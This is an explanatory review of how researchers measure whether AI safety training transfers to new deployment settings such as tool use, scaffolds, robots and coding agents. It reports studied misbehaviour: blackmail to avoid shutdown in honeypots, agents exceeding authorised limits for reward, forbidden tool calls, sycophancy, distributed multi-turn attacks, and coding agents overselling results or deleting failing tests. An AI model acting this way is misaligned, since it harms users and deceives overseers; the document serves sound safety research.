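# Randomised and observational evidence on whether AI safety training transfers to new deployments

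## What transfer means and what each kind of study compares

Safety training is the part of a language model's training meant to prevent harmful or unauthorised behaviour. Developers may show the model examples of refused requests or reward honest answers over deceptive ones. Much of this training has used chat, in which a person types a message and the model answers in text. After release, a company may connect the same model to a database, give it a browser, or build it into software that works through a long task unattended. A model's deployment setting consists of its users, tasks, system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), tools, surrounding software and safeguards. Safety training transfers when it reduces misbehaviour in a deployment setting that the training did not cover. Researchers look for transfer in experiments and in the records of deployed systems.

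*Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) reports a small experiment on whether refusal training without tools transfers to tool use. The researchers took seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and trained each one further on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 ordinary instructions with helpful answers. None of these examples involved a tool. They then gave the models a tool that fetches web pages, sent them 296 new harmful requests, each with a web address, and measured how often they called the tool. Mistral-Nemo-12B's call rate on harmful requests fell the most, by 61.5 percentage points, while Hermes-3's fell by 54.8 points and Llama-3.1-8B's by 19.6.

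Those three models still fetched the page for 95 to 99% of harmless requests, so the training had not simply broken their use of the tool. It may have done so in the other four models. Two of them stopped calling the tool for harmless requests, one produced repeated fragments of tool calls, and the last one's call rate on harmless requests dropped to 80.7%. Nawal and colleagues call the study a pilot, with one training run per model, and count only the results from the first three models as evidence that refusal training can transfer.

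### The effect of safety training

The effect of safety training in a setting *d* is the misbehaviour rate in *d* without the training minus the rate with it. A misbehaviour rate is the share of responses or sessions that a fixed grading procedure marks as a given kind of misbehaviour. In the experiment above, the misbehaviour was a tool call in response to a harmful request.

Statisticians write effects like this with potential outcomes, a notation that Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, sets out under the name of the statistician Donald Rubin. Take a single case: one input together with everything that surrounds it in the setting. Y(1) equals 1 if the safety-trained version of the model misbehaves on that case and 0 if it does not. Y(0) records the same thing for the version without the training. Both quantities exist for every case, whichever version actually handled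 it. The effect is then

τ(d) = E[Y(0) | d] − E[Y(1) | d]

where E stands for an average, "| d" restricts that average to cases from setting *d*, and τ (tau) is the effect. If the version without the training misbehaves in 40 cases out of 100 and the trained version in 10, τ(d) is 0.40 − 0.10, or 30 percentage points. Holland subtracts in the opposite order; with the order used here, a positive number means that the training helped. Since a model usually picks its words partly at random, it may misbehave on one run of an input and behave well on the next, and in that case Y(1) and Y(0) are best read as shares of repeated runs.

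Transfer means that τ(d) stays well above zero in settings outside the training. How large it must be depends on what the model can do in those settings. Most people would want a larger effect for an agent that makes payments than for one that summarises web pages.

Holland stresses that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause, so "without the training" needs a precise definition. Nawal and colleagues used models that their makers had already trained to follow instructions. The 19.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B are therefore the effect of training the released model on 160 extra examples. A comparison with a model trained only to predict text would measure a different effect and might well give a bigger number.

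A study therefore needs to state its estimand, the exact quantity it is trying to estimate. Lundberg, Johnson and Stewart (2021), in *What Is Your Estimand?*, ask researchers to define that quantity without reference to any statistical model. *Theoretical and empirical estimands*, which applies their advice to foreign aid, requires the definition to contain a hypothetical intervention, a quantity for each unit, and a target population. In the tool experiment, the intervention is the extra refusal training, the quantity is whether the model calls the tool on a given harmful request, and the target population is a set of 296 English requests that come with a web address.

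Changing any of these can change the answer considerably. Before the extra training, Mistral-7B called the tool on only 7.8% of harmful requests, by far the lowest rate of the seven models, which makes it look like the safest. But it gave harmful answers to 67.2% of those requests, among the worst rates, mostly using what it already knew. The grader's cut-off also matters. Across the seven models, a stricter one lowers the average rate of harmful answers after a call from 74.5% to 59.5%.

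### Three questions about a new setting

People who ask whether safety training "still works" in a new setting may want to know any of three things:

- Does the training have an effect there?
- How large is the effect compared with the original setting?
- How often does the trained model misbehave there?

The answers can point in different directions, as some invented numbers show.

| Setting | Misbehaviour without the training | Misbehaviour with it | Effect | Share of misbehaviour removed |
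|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, as in training | 60% | 5% | 55 points | 92% |
| Web-browsing agent | 50% | 20% | 30 points | 60% |
| Coding agent | 10% | 1% | 9 points | 90% |
| Spreadsheet assistant | 2% | 2% | 0 points | 0% |

The spreadsheet assistant misbehaves less often than the chat model, but not because of the training. Perhaps its users rarely ask for anything harmful. Its low misbehaviour rate is therefore not evidence of transfer. The training lowers the browsing agent's rate by 30 percentage points, yet that agent still has the highest rate with the training, at 20%. The effect on the coding agent is much smaller than the effect on the browsing agent in percentage points but much larger as a proportion, so a claim that an effect "shrank" between settings means little unless the scale is known.

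The spreadsheet problem also arises in real studies. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same harmful requests as plain chat and again with tools available. Depending on the model, between 10 and 52% of the requests it refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call in the ordinary tool version. Command-R 7B looks safest, at 10%, but Gupta and colleagues attribute its low rate partly to its reluctance to use tools. It made a call on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. On harmless requests it called a tool 40% of the time, compared with 83% for Llama-3.1-70B.

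The study has no version of any model without safety training, so it cannot give τ(d). For example, Qwen3-14B made unsafe calls on 52% of the requests, which is consistent with either substantial transfer or none. If it would have made unsafe calls on nearly all of those requests without safety training, the training transferred a good deal but still left a serious problem. If it would have made them on about half anyway, the training had no effect once tools were present.

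The same gap explains an apparent contradiction in the literature. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, conclude from tests of six frontier models that text safety does not transfer to tool-call safety, while Nawal and colleagues report that it sometimes does. Both findings can be true because the studies made different comparisons. Cartagena and Teixeira compared two outputs of the same trained model, counting interactions in which it refused in writing but made the forbidden call. Nawal and colleagues also saw that pattern, in 33.6% of the harmful calls their models made before extra training on written refusals. They then found that this training reduced harmful calls in three models. Cartagena and Teixeira also warn that a rate of 0% on their measure does not indicate safety, since a model that never refuses in writing would score 0% too.

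Two kinds of safety training can have the same effect in one setting and different effects in others, so a single figure for "the effect of safety training" would hide those differences. In Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in honeypots, which are fictional test scenarios where a model working on its own could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on similar scenarios, with responses that included ethical reasoning about the situation, cut the misbehaviour rate from 22% to about 3%, and a larger set of the same kind cut it to about 1%. The researchers matched that result with a dataset one twenty-eighth the size, made up only of chats in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma. On a broader automated assessment, the model trained on these chats did better overall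 than the models trained on scenarios similar to the test.

### What randomisation does

A pupil who has spent a year on a new arithmetic course cannot also spend that year on the old one. Holland uses this example to illustrate what he calls the fundamental problem of causal inference, which is that nobody can observe both potential outcomes for the same unit. Researchers usually estimate an average effect instead, by giving the course to some pupils and not to others and comparing the groups. The comparison is fair if the groups are alike. Random assignment makes them alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure, and the remaining chance differences shrink as the groups grow.

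In a randomised experiment, chance decides which model or setting each case gets, whereas an observational study uses records of cases where users, developers or operators decided. Those records give the trained model's misbehaviour rate only on the cases that reached it, which can differ widely from E[Y(1) | d], its rate over all cases in the setting. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a router, a program that sends each query to one of several models. If the router sends harder queries to the larger model, the logs can make that model look worse than it is. This is an example of confounding, in which something affects both which model runs and how often misbehaviour occurs or gets recorded.

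Language models offer a way around this problem that patients and pupils do not. In Holland's second example, a light switch, most people would say they know both outcomes because they can flick the switch and look. This assumes that the light would behave the same at another time and that flicking the switch once does not change what happens next. A saved copy of a model that starts each run with a blank memory comes close to meeting both assumptions. Researchers can send the same input to the trained and untrained versions, as many times as they like, and observe Y(1) and Y(0) for a single case. When every version handles every case, no one chooses which cases each version gets, so random assignment is unnecessary.

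Giving both versions of a model the same input doesn't guarantee the same conditions, because an agent may keep notes from earlier sessions, a live website may change between runs, or a company may update a hosted model without notice. The result may also depend on the training run. Nawal and colleagues trained each model once, and a second run with a different random seed would have produced a slightly different model and perhaps a noticeably different result. The comparison also requires access to both versions. Outsiders can make their own pair from an open-weight model, but for a closed model usually only the developer has a copy from before the safety training. This partly explains why so much outside research reports how often the trained model misbehaves but doesn't measure the effect of the training.

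What a study measures also depends on what researchers assign. If they assign the model, by sending cases from one setting to the trained or the untrained version, they get τ(d). If they keep the trained model and assign the setting, they learn how the setting changes that model's behaviour. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports results of the second kind: the models refused harmful requests less often once they had tools, and less often still when the instructions told them to act with those tools. This is worrying, but it does not show how much of the training's effect survived. In the invented table, moving the trained model from chat to browsing raises its misbehaviour by 15 points, from 5 to 20%. The effect of the training drops by 25 points, from 55 to 30, because the untrained model's misbehaviour also falls by 10 points. To measure the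 drop in the training's effect, a study has to run both versions in both settings.

A study can also randomly assign each user to a version, which they then use as they please. A user who meets a refusal may rephrase the request, go elsewhere or give up, and the measured effect includes these responses, which rerunning a fixed input would miss. However, the effective sample is smaller than the number of sessions, since a thousand sessions from ten people are closer to ten observations than to a thousand. If users share tricks with people in the other group, the two groups are also no longer independent.

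### Internal and external validity

A study has internal validity to the extent that the training caused the difference it reports, for the models and cases it compared. It has external validity to the extent that its result holds for other models, cases and settings. The terms come from the psychologist Donald Campbell. Internal validity depends largely on the rule that determines which unit gets which treatment, which Rubin's framework calls the assignment mechanism and emphasises.

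Nawal and colleagues can fairly claim internal validity for their three clean results because the test requests were new to the models, each model received the same requests before and after the training, and harmless requests served as a check on general damage. External validity is less certain because they tested models far smaller than the ones most people use, with requests in English and one tool that can only read web pages. That setting is very different from an agent that can send money. Laboratory tests also carry the risk of evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result.

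External validity is harder to set aside in studies of transfer than in most fields, because a claim of transfer is about settings beyond those anyone prepared for. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on scenarios like the blackmail test, but still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. The improvement on the test was real, but using it to predict the model's behaviour elsewhere would have given too optimistic an estimate.

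Observational studies have the advantage of real users and real tasks, but their results do not necessarily generalise. In a post on how it measures alignment, OpenAI notes that changes in users, tasks and settings complicate comparisons between models, and that monitors may miss misbehaviour. OpenAI also monitors how its models are used inside the company, but cautions that this use reflects its own researchers' workflows and may not generalise to other deployment settings.

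## Controlled experiments that put the same model in different settings

In a crossed design, researchers run every model on every request in every setting. Gringras (2026) used this design in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, running six models on 2,617 test questions in four configurations, for a total of 62,808 records. One configuration was a direct call to the model. The other three were scaffolds, which are programs around a model that give it tools, memory or a multi-step procedure.

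### How a crossed design works

All six models answer every request in all four configurations, so the choice of model cannot cause confounding. An uneven mix of hard and easy questions can't explain differences between models or configurations.

The comparison takes place within each request. Let Yᵢ(s) equal 1 if a model misbehaves on request i in setting s, and 0 if it does not. The effect of moving the model from chat to an agent is the average of Yᵢ(agent) − Yᵢ(chat) over all n requests, and the variance of that average is

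(σ²ₐ + σ²꜀ − 2ρσₐσ꜀) / n

where σ²ₐ and σ²꜀ are the variances of the outcome in the agent and in chat, and ρ is the correlation between the two. Suppose a model misbehaves on 20% of 400 requests in chat and 25% as an agent, with a correlation of 0.6 because the same requests tend to cause trouble in both. The standard error of the 5-point difference is then about 1.9 points. With a separate set of 400 requests for each setting it would be about 2.9.

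Randomisation still matters in some experiments. A live user can meet only one version of a model for the first time, so a company that wants to know how users respond has to assign them to versions at random. An agent that edits a database changes the conditions for the next run, so if researchers cannot restore the database, they should randomise the order of the runs. Random order also helps if a provider updates a hosted model partway through, because the update then affects all the settings about equally.

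Gringras had a related problem with a test of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. All 2,000 of the test's records for Gemini 3 Pro turned out to come from the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gringras excluded these and 696 other faulty records, which left 60,112 for analysis and no sycophancy results for Gemini.

### Models with and without the training

*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) estimates the effect of safety training by comparing versions of Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, with and without that training in simulated office work. In one task, the agent completes computing jobs and may send some to an outside service, up to an authorised number of requests. The instructions state this limit, but nothing stops the agent from exceeding it, and doing so gets more work done. The software logs every breach.

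Shen trained two versions by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and the training strengthens whatever earned a high score. One version earned points only for the work, and the other also lost 1 point for any run that broke a rule. In one of Shen's tasks, the best run within the rules earns 0.87 and a run that breaks them can earn 0.91. The penalty lowers 0.91 to −0.09, so obeying the rules scores higher. A penalty has this effect only if it exceeds the gap between the two scores, here 0.04.

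Shen then tested the starting model and both trained versions on new tasks. The table gives the share of attempts that broke a rule. The training used tasks about rationing resources for the first four rows and only software repair for the last.

| Test | Starting model | Points for work only | Points for work, minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request limit, as in training | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
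| A separate limit for each account | 34.4% | 81.3% | 15.6% |
| Publishing work while the required evidence changes | 32.8% | 46.9% | 10.9% |
| The same, with a permission withdrawn and later granted anew | 57.8% | 54.7% | 43.8% |
| Dividing a budget, after training on software repair | 62.9% | 74.2% | 62.9% |

How well the training transferred depends on which model is used for comparison. Rule-breaking was lower with the penalty than in the version that earned points only for work, by 67 percentage points on the familiar task, 36 when the evidence requirements changed, and 11 in each of the last two rows. This effect appears to shrink as the setting gets further from the training. Compared with the starting model, the reduction was 19, 19, 22 and 14 points in the first four rows and zero in the last.

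The two baselines differ because rewarding work alone taught the model to break rules, especially on tasks like those in training. Much of the 67 points therefore reflects rule-breaking that the penalty prevented. The work-only version is the better baseline for a developer who intends to train on such tasks anyway, because it isolates the penalty's effect. A customer who wants to know whether the new release is safer than the old one needs a comparison with the starting model.

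Shen also counted only the rule-breaking that earned more than any run within the rules could have, a narrower measure that can give more favourable results. In the last row, this occurred in 32% of the starting model's attempts, compared with 45% for the work-only version and 27% for the penalised one. On an earlier set of 24 budget tasks, the two trained versions differed by 16.7 points, with a 95% interval from 4.2 to 31.3. The interval accounts for the choice of tasks but not for random variation between training runs, because Shen compared one model of each kind.

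New wording alone could also affect the results. Shen rewrote the publishing task, with its changing evidence requirements, for four industries while keeping the underlying rules the same. The penalised version finished the work within the rules in 88% of attempts in warehousing, 83% in both finance and manufacturing, and only 46% in public services. It beat the work-only version in all four industries, by 12.5 to 50 percentage points.

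The order of training also seems to matter. When Shen added the penalty to a model that had already learned to exceed its request limit, the model still broke a rule in 34 of 48 attempts, compared with 44 of 48 for a model that continued without the penalty. The version penalised from the start broke a rule in 4 of 48 attempts, though on a different set of tasks. All of these results come from one small model in artificial workplaces with explicit rules, and Shen leaves open whether they hold for larger models.

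Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Reassembling Distributed Risk*, tested whether protection carries over to new tools. They studied attacks that spread a harmful goal over several harmless-looking messages. They left three small models unchanged and trained an extra module for each. Before every action, the module condenses the conversation so far into an internal signal and feeds it to the model. To train the module, the researchers showed each model the whole harmful goal stated openly, collected its safe responses, and taught the module to produce the same behaviour when the goal was spread out.

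The training examples came from a single kind of tool. With the module in place, attacks succeeded less than 8% of the time overall and less than 7% of the time with eight kinds of tool not used in training. With the strongest competing defence, roughly 20 to 34% of attacks succeeded. Dai and colleagues also report that the models kept working normally on harmless tasks, so the low attack success rates were not the result of refusing everything.

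This design has an advantage over most safety training because switching off the module gives an exact copy of the model without it. But the success rate below 7% only measures misbehaviour with the module on, and the size of the effect with each tool also depends on how often attacks succeed there with it off. Someone also has to install the module, which requires access to the model's internals, and training that alters the model itself may transfer differently. Along with the small refusal-training pilot by Nawal and colleagues, the two studies show that safety training can reduce misbehaviour in settings it did not cover, though none of the three used a model of the size that most people talk to.

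### The same trained model in different settings

Experiments on the largest models mostly keep the released model and change what surrounds it, so they measure the effect of the setting.

Gringras's study is the most carefully planned of them. Gringras preregistered it, publishing the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. The questions covered social bias, common misconceptions, sycophancy, and whether the model refuses harmful requests while answering harmless ones that sound similar. One scaffold let the model alternate between reasoning and using simple tools. Another had a second copy of the model criticise the first answer. The third, called map-reduce, split each question into parts, sent each part to a separate model call, and combined the results in a final call.

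Under the study's plan, any difference smaller than 2 percentage points counted as equivalent to no difference. On average across all models and tests, the tool scaffold and the critic each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 points, which is within that margin. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1), or about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

Gringras traced the questions through the scaffold and found that the loss came from a change in question format, so it doesn't show that splitting up a task weakens safety training. Three of the four tests were multiple choice, and when the scaffold split a question it usually dropped the answer options. The separate calls therefore answered an open question, and only the final call received the options again. In an earlier blog post on the study, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, Gringras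 reports that putting the options back recovered between 40 and 89% of the loss.

A further experiment measured the effect of answer format alone. Asking the same sycophancy questions without answer options raised the share of safe answers by 19.6 points. For social bias, the rise was 4.8 points in the current paper but 16.2 in the earlier post. Removing the options also lowered the score on a general knowledge test, unrelated to safety, by 9.2 points. Software extracted the multiple-choice answers while another model judged the open ones, so these differences combine changes in the model's behaviour with the change in grading.

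The averages also hid large differences between models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce had almost no effect on average, but it cut the share of answers that resisted the user's opinion from 49.0% to 32.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and raised it from 11.0% to 29.8% for Llama 4. This narrowed the gap between the two models from 38 points to about 2. A developer who tested only one of them would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

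According to the post, instructing models to check their answers for bias worsened their scores on the bias test, by 2.3 points for Opus 4.6 and 22.0 points for Mistral Large 2, while similar instructions about misconceptions improved scores on the misconceptions test. Gringras argues that reconsidering answers leads a model to overturn correct ones where it already does well and to catch mistakes where it does badly.

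Three of the five directional predictions in the original plan failed. Gringras had expected the critic to make models refuse more harmless requests, but it made them refuse fewer. Gringras also departed from the plan by replacing the original sycophancy questions, which turned out to test factual knowledge, adding one of the six models after registration, and changing the main statistical model. Opus 4.6 helped build the test software, although the map-reduce result holds without that model. These disclosures make the study easier to trust than one without a plan. However, the study tested quiz questions in simple scaffolds, and each result reflects a scaffold and its prompts together.

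Gupta and colleagues studied actions instead. They wrote 2,304 prompts in matched groups of three: a plain chat request, a version with tools, and a version with tools and added pressure to comply. Each model faced 384 groups built around a harmful request in finance, healthcare, education or law. Fixed rules checked every tool call for forbidden actions, such as using a protected record without authorisation. They wrongly flagged only 1.4 to 3.4% of runs on harmless requests.

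Qwen3-14B made unsafe calls on 52% of the harmful requests that it had refused in chat. Adding pressure raised this to 66% (the 95% interval extends no more than 9 points either way). Pressure was not the main cause, because most of the unsafe calls occurred without it. Among the other four models, pressure raised the figure by 6 points in one, left it unchanged in two and lowered it slightly in one.

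In several models, the operator's standing instructions made more difference than the pressure did. The table gives the share of requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call when no pressure was added.

| Model | Neutral instructions | Reminders about safety | Encouragement to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 63% | 39% | 58% |
| Mistral-7B | 25% | 23% | 49% |
| Command-R 7B | 8% | 4% | 18% |
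| Gemma 3 27B | 25% | 3% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 37% | 11% | 25% |

Gupta and colleagues looked for a cause by searching inside each model for a pattern of activity that accompanies refusal in chat. In four of the five models the pattern was weaker when tools were available, and all five made more unsafe calls when it was weaker. Restoring the pattern to its chat level stopped between 13 and 34% of those calls in four models and 90% in Gemma, mostly because the models made no call at all. The weakening therefore doesn't fully explain the unsafe calls. The study can't show whether the tools themselves caused the rest, because the prompts with tools also named specific tools and asked the model to use them.

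Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, extended the comparison from software to a robot. They gave seven frontier models five dangerous tasks, including heating a pressurised can and putting a lithium battery in water. In chat, a user named the objects and asked for instructions. As robot controllers, the models either wrote a program or saw camera images and moved two mechanical arms step by step.

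The models refused 73% of the chat requests. In a simulation of the robot, they refused 25% of the tasks when they wrote programs and 19% when they moved the arms' grippers. Six of the models then controlled a real robot and refused 18% of 612 trials. Three of them also controlled its joints directly and refused 41% of 252 trials, compared with 31% in the simulation. GPT-5.6 Sol, which refused every chat request, refused none of its trials on the real robot.

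A model might comply because it cannot tell what an object is, which would be a failure of perception rather than of safety training. Sun and colleagues tested this by giving the simulated robot the same list of objects as in chat, and refusals stayed at 18%. The models had refused 172 of 210 requests involving the can, the battery and a toaster when given the list in a text conversation, but they refused none when they had the list and controlled the arms.

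However, a model can identify an object without considering its danger. In the 174 runs on the real robot in which a model agreed to heat the can, it never mentioned pressure, explosion or fire, although the same models mention these hazards in chat. In another test, with a doll and a knife on the table, GPT-5.6 Sol refused to use the knife on the doll in every text conversation but attempted it in every simulated trial with the same object list.

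That task is also an exception to the overall pattern. Both Claude models agreed to all ten of their chat requests about the doll, while the seven models together refused 18 of 35 attempts with the simulated arms. On the real robot, about half of the refusals before any movement were based on the possibility that the doll was a real infant, a doubt that came from the camera images and not from the text description.

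The drop from 73% to 18% is too large to be due to chance, but the 612 trials used only five scenes, each with one wording, so they give much less information about dangerous robot tasks in general than 612 different tasks would. Sun and colleagues also warn that models may refuse more often when they recognise a test. If so, they would refuse even less often outside the laboratory.

### A theoretical argument that safety transfers less well than ability

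Refusals that models have learned in chat often fail to carry over, which is puzzling if the models understand the tasks. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue that better training may not fully solve the problem. They think that how to do a task safely depends on the task's details in a more complicated way than how to do it at all. An agent that has learned from some tasks would then find it harder to work out how to do a new task safely than how to do it at all.

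They prove a version of this for a simple mathematical agent that controls a system with state x. At each step the agent takes an action u, and the state becomes

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + Dwₜ

where w is an outside disturbance and A, B and D are fixed matrices. The agent loses xᵀQx + uᵀRu at each step. The matrix Q defines the task, since it sets how costly each departure from the target is, while R sets the cost of acting. The best policy is to multiply the state by a matrix K that depends on Q.

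Slutzky and colleagues compare two such policies. K_unsafe(Q) performs best on average when disturbances are random. K_safe(Q) performs best in the worst case, when disturbances do as much damage as their limited total size allows. Safety in the theorem therefore means coping with bad conditions and does not cover refusing requests or avoiding forbidden actions.

The argument then asks how fast each policy changes as the task changes. The Lipschitz constant of a function, written Lip, is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input. If it is small, similar tasks need similar policies, and an agent can work out a new case from its neighbours. If it is large, a slight change in the task can demand a very different policy, and perfect performance on the training tasks says little about the next one. Under three assumptions, the theorem states that

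Lip(K_safe) ≥ α³ / [‖A‖ (2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)] × Lip(K_unsafe)

where ‖·‖ is the most that a matrix can stretch a vector, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well the matrices line up. Take the simplest case, in which α, ‖B‖ and ‖R⁻¹‖ all equal 1. The factor becomes 1/(6‖A‖). If ‖A‖ is 0.05, the safe policy is at least 3.3 times as sensitive to the task as the unsafe one. If ‖A‖ is 0.2, the factor is 0.83, and the theorem no longer guarantees that the safe policy is more sensitive at all.

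The first assumption is that ‖A‖ is below a limit (about 0.26 in this example), so that the system settles quickly when left alone. The second is that A, B and D are symmetric and that A, B, D and R can be multiplied in any order without changing the product. The third is a technical condition that excludes certain zero values. In simulations, the safe policy remained more sensitive when the assumptions failed and when the factor fell below 1, so the assumptions may be necessary for the proof but not for the result.

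Slutzky and colleagues also trained agents to imitate either a teacher that followed safety requirements or one that ignored them. The table shows the average distance between the agent's actions and its teacher's, on training tasks and on new ones. The scales differ from row to row.

| Agent | Safe teacher, training tasks | Safe teacher, new tasks | Unsafe teacher, training tasks | Unsafe teacher, new tasks |
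|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical system above | 2.2 | 4,018 | 1.4 | 34 |
| Simulated drone avoiding forbidden areas | 0.6 | 145 | 0.3 | 25 |
| Simulated drone coping with disturbances | 0.7 | 194 | 0.3 | 25 |
| Language model handling customer records | 16.5 | 25.9 | 15.8 | 16.9 |

The pattern holds in every row, but it is far weaker for the language model, which had only about a billion parameters, than for the mathematical system. The errors measure how far an agent departs from its teacher, which may not match how much harm it does. For example, a safe teacher that warns users about invalid email addresses gives its pupil more to copy, and so more ways to differ from it.

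The theory covers only learning by imitation. Shen's agents learned from the consequences of their own actions, so their success with changing evidence requirements doesn't contradict it. The theorem also doesn't rule out transfer, since it compares two levels of difficulty and doesn't establish whether the effect of safety training falls to zero. If the argument is right, developers should expect agents to be more competent than safe at new tasks, and training on more tasks of the same kind may not fix this. Slutzky and colleagues suggest looking for task representations that simplify the link between a task and its safe execution.

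### Why the results point in different directions

Refusals fell sharply in the move to the robot. Two of Gringras's scaffolds made almost no difference on average, and the third made Llama 4 less sycophantic. Some of this variation reflects real differences between settings and models, but much of it comes from differences in what the researchers counted.

In Gupta and colleagues' results, the effect of tools depends on which requests are counted. Their main measure covers only requests that a model refused in chat. It leaves out those the model accepted in chat but did not act on with tools, so it can show tools making a model less safe but not safer. Their figures also allow a comparison over all harmful requests. Qwen3-14B failed to refuse 25% of them in chat and made unsafe calls on 54% with tools, and for Llama-3.1-70B the figures were 24% and 29%. But the figure was lower with tools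 for Mistral-7B (57% in chat and 35% with tools), Gemma (37% and 17%) and Command-R (33% and 11%).

By that count, three of the five models look safer with tools. This comparison is also unfair, because failing to refuse in chat and making a forbidden tool call are different outcomes, and Command-R's figure is low partly because it tends not to use tools. Still, the same records can be used to argue that models are safer or less safe with tools, and a reader who sees only the percentage of refusals that "failed to transfer" will not know that overall misbehaviour may have fallen.

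A setting can also change how hard the task is, as well as the temptation to misbehave. To control a robot, a model must recognise an object in a picture and predict what will happen to it. Models that fail at either step will comply with a harmful request even if they are no more willing to do harm. Map-reduce changed the task by removing the answer options. Developers need to know about these problems because they are real features of deployment, but more refusal training is unlikely to fix them.

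Grading adds another source of disagreement. Gringras found that detecting refusals by keyword search, rather than with a model that reads the whole answer, would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings. The choice of test accounted for 15.1% of the variation in results and the choice of scaffold for only 0.5%, so two teams that test the same scaffold with different questions could easily disagree.

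None of these experiments can measure how often a deployed model misbehaves, because researchers wrote or selected the requests, and harmful ones are far more common in a safety test than in ordinary use. The overall rate is a weighted average, Σₖ wₖrₖ, where rₖ is the misbehaviour rate for requests of type k and wₖ is the share of such requests in use. The experiments estimate rₖ but not wₖ. If an agent misbehaves on 50% of harmful requests and 0.1% of harmless ones, its overall rate is 0.15% when one request in a thousand is harmful and about 5% when one in ten is.

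Replaying logged conversations through a new model makes the mix of requests more realistic, but the people in those conversations can't react to the new answers. A company may also add filters, permission checks and human approval that a laboratory leaves out. A model that fails in a test might therefore do little damage in a well-protected product, or more than expected in a poorly protected one.

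### Live experiments with users

Companies can also experiment during real use by running A/B tests, in which they randomly assign users to the current version of a product or a new one and compare the groups. They could in principle use this method to estimate the effect of safety training, although giving some users a less safe model raises ethical problems.

Such a test provides evidence only about the outcome it measures. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said its tests with users had looked favourable before the release.

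A properly randomised test can still miss an increase in sycophancy. People often enjoy agreement, so a more sycophantic model may well get higher approval and more use, and a test that measures those outcomes will correctly show an improvement in them. Adding more users to the original test would only have made those estimates more precise. To detect the increase in sycophancy, a company would have to grade conversations from both groups for it, using the same procedure, and decide beforehand how large an increase would stop the release.

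## Counting misbehaviour in deployed systems

A company can also grade logged conversations with a released model, without running an experiment. Counting the misbehaviour in them gives a rate for real use, which laboratory tests cannot provide.

### From logs to a rate

Researchers who want such a rate usually work through six steps:

1. Choose the traffic, such as one month of sessions on a single product. This choice fixes the population that the rate describes.
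2. Remove names, passwords and other identifying details, and leave out people who have not agreed to this use of their data.
3. Draw a sample, since the full logs may run to millions of sessions.
4. Grade each session with a fixed procedure. The grader is now usually another language model with written instructions, because people read long agent sessions slowly.
5. Check the grader against sessions that people have labelled by hand.
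6. Divide the number of sessions with misbehaviour by the number graded, and report the result with its margin of error.

How a study samples conversations depends on whether it aims to find failures or count them. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) aimed to find them. The study, done at OpenAI, used ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allowed it. Language models picked out conversations in which the user's mood got worse, then judged whether ChatGPT had done something wrong. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

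Targeting conversations in which the user's mood worsens makes the search for violations more efficient, but the violation rate in that sample is not the rate for ChatGPT as a whole. Suppose mood worsens in 10% of conversations, and 4% of those contain a violation, compared with 2% of the rest. The overall rate is then 2.2% (0.1 × 4% + 0.9 × 2%), but someone who graded only the first group would report 4%.

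### A study of coding agents

Coding agents suit this kind of study because their logs record every command as well as every message. The research organisation Transluce graded about 8,600 real sessions for *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026). Some came from its own staff, and the rest came from *SWE-chat* (2026), a public collection of almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 code repositories whose developers had opted in to publishing their agents' logs. According to the *SWE-chat* paper, these developers are early adopters and may not resemble other users.

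Transluce looked for two behaviours, overselling and monitor evasion. An agent oversells when it leads the user to think the work is in a better state than the evidence in the session supports, for example by reporting that tests passed when it never ran them. Monitor evasion means weakening a check on its own work without the user's permission, for example by deleting a failing test or skipping a required review. A case counted as severe if the conduct was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going into a live product.

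Claude Opus 5 graded the sessions using detailed written rules. Claude Fable drafted the rules from a rough description and some annotated examples, and the researchers edited the draft. They then tried the rules on 100 random sessions, read the cases marked severe, compared the results with a small set of hand-labelled sessions, and rewrote the rules where the grader had gone wrong. After several rounds, they had a third model, GPT-5.6 Sol, argue against every severe verdict and revised the rules again where the two models disagreed.

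| Source of sessions | Monitor evasion, all cases | Monitor evasion, severe | Overselling, all cases | Overselling, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 14.7% | 1.9% | 34.7% | 1.8% |
| Transluce's staff | 0.7% | 0.0% | 5.7% | 0.1% |

Transluce's headline figure of around 2% for each behaviour is therefore the rate of severe cases in SWE-chat. Pooling SWE-chat with Transluce's own sessions would give about 1.1% for each, but that figure depends mostly on how many of those sessions Transluce chose to include.

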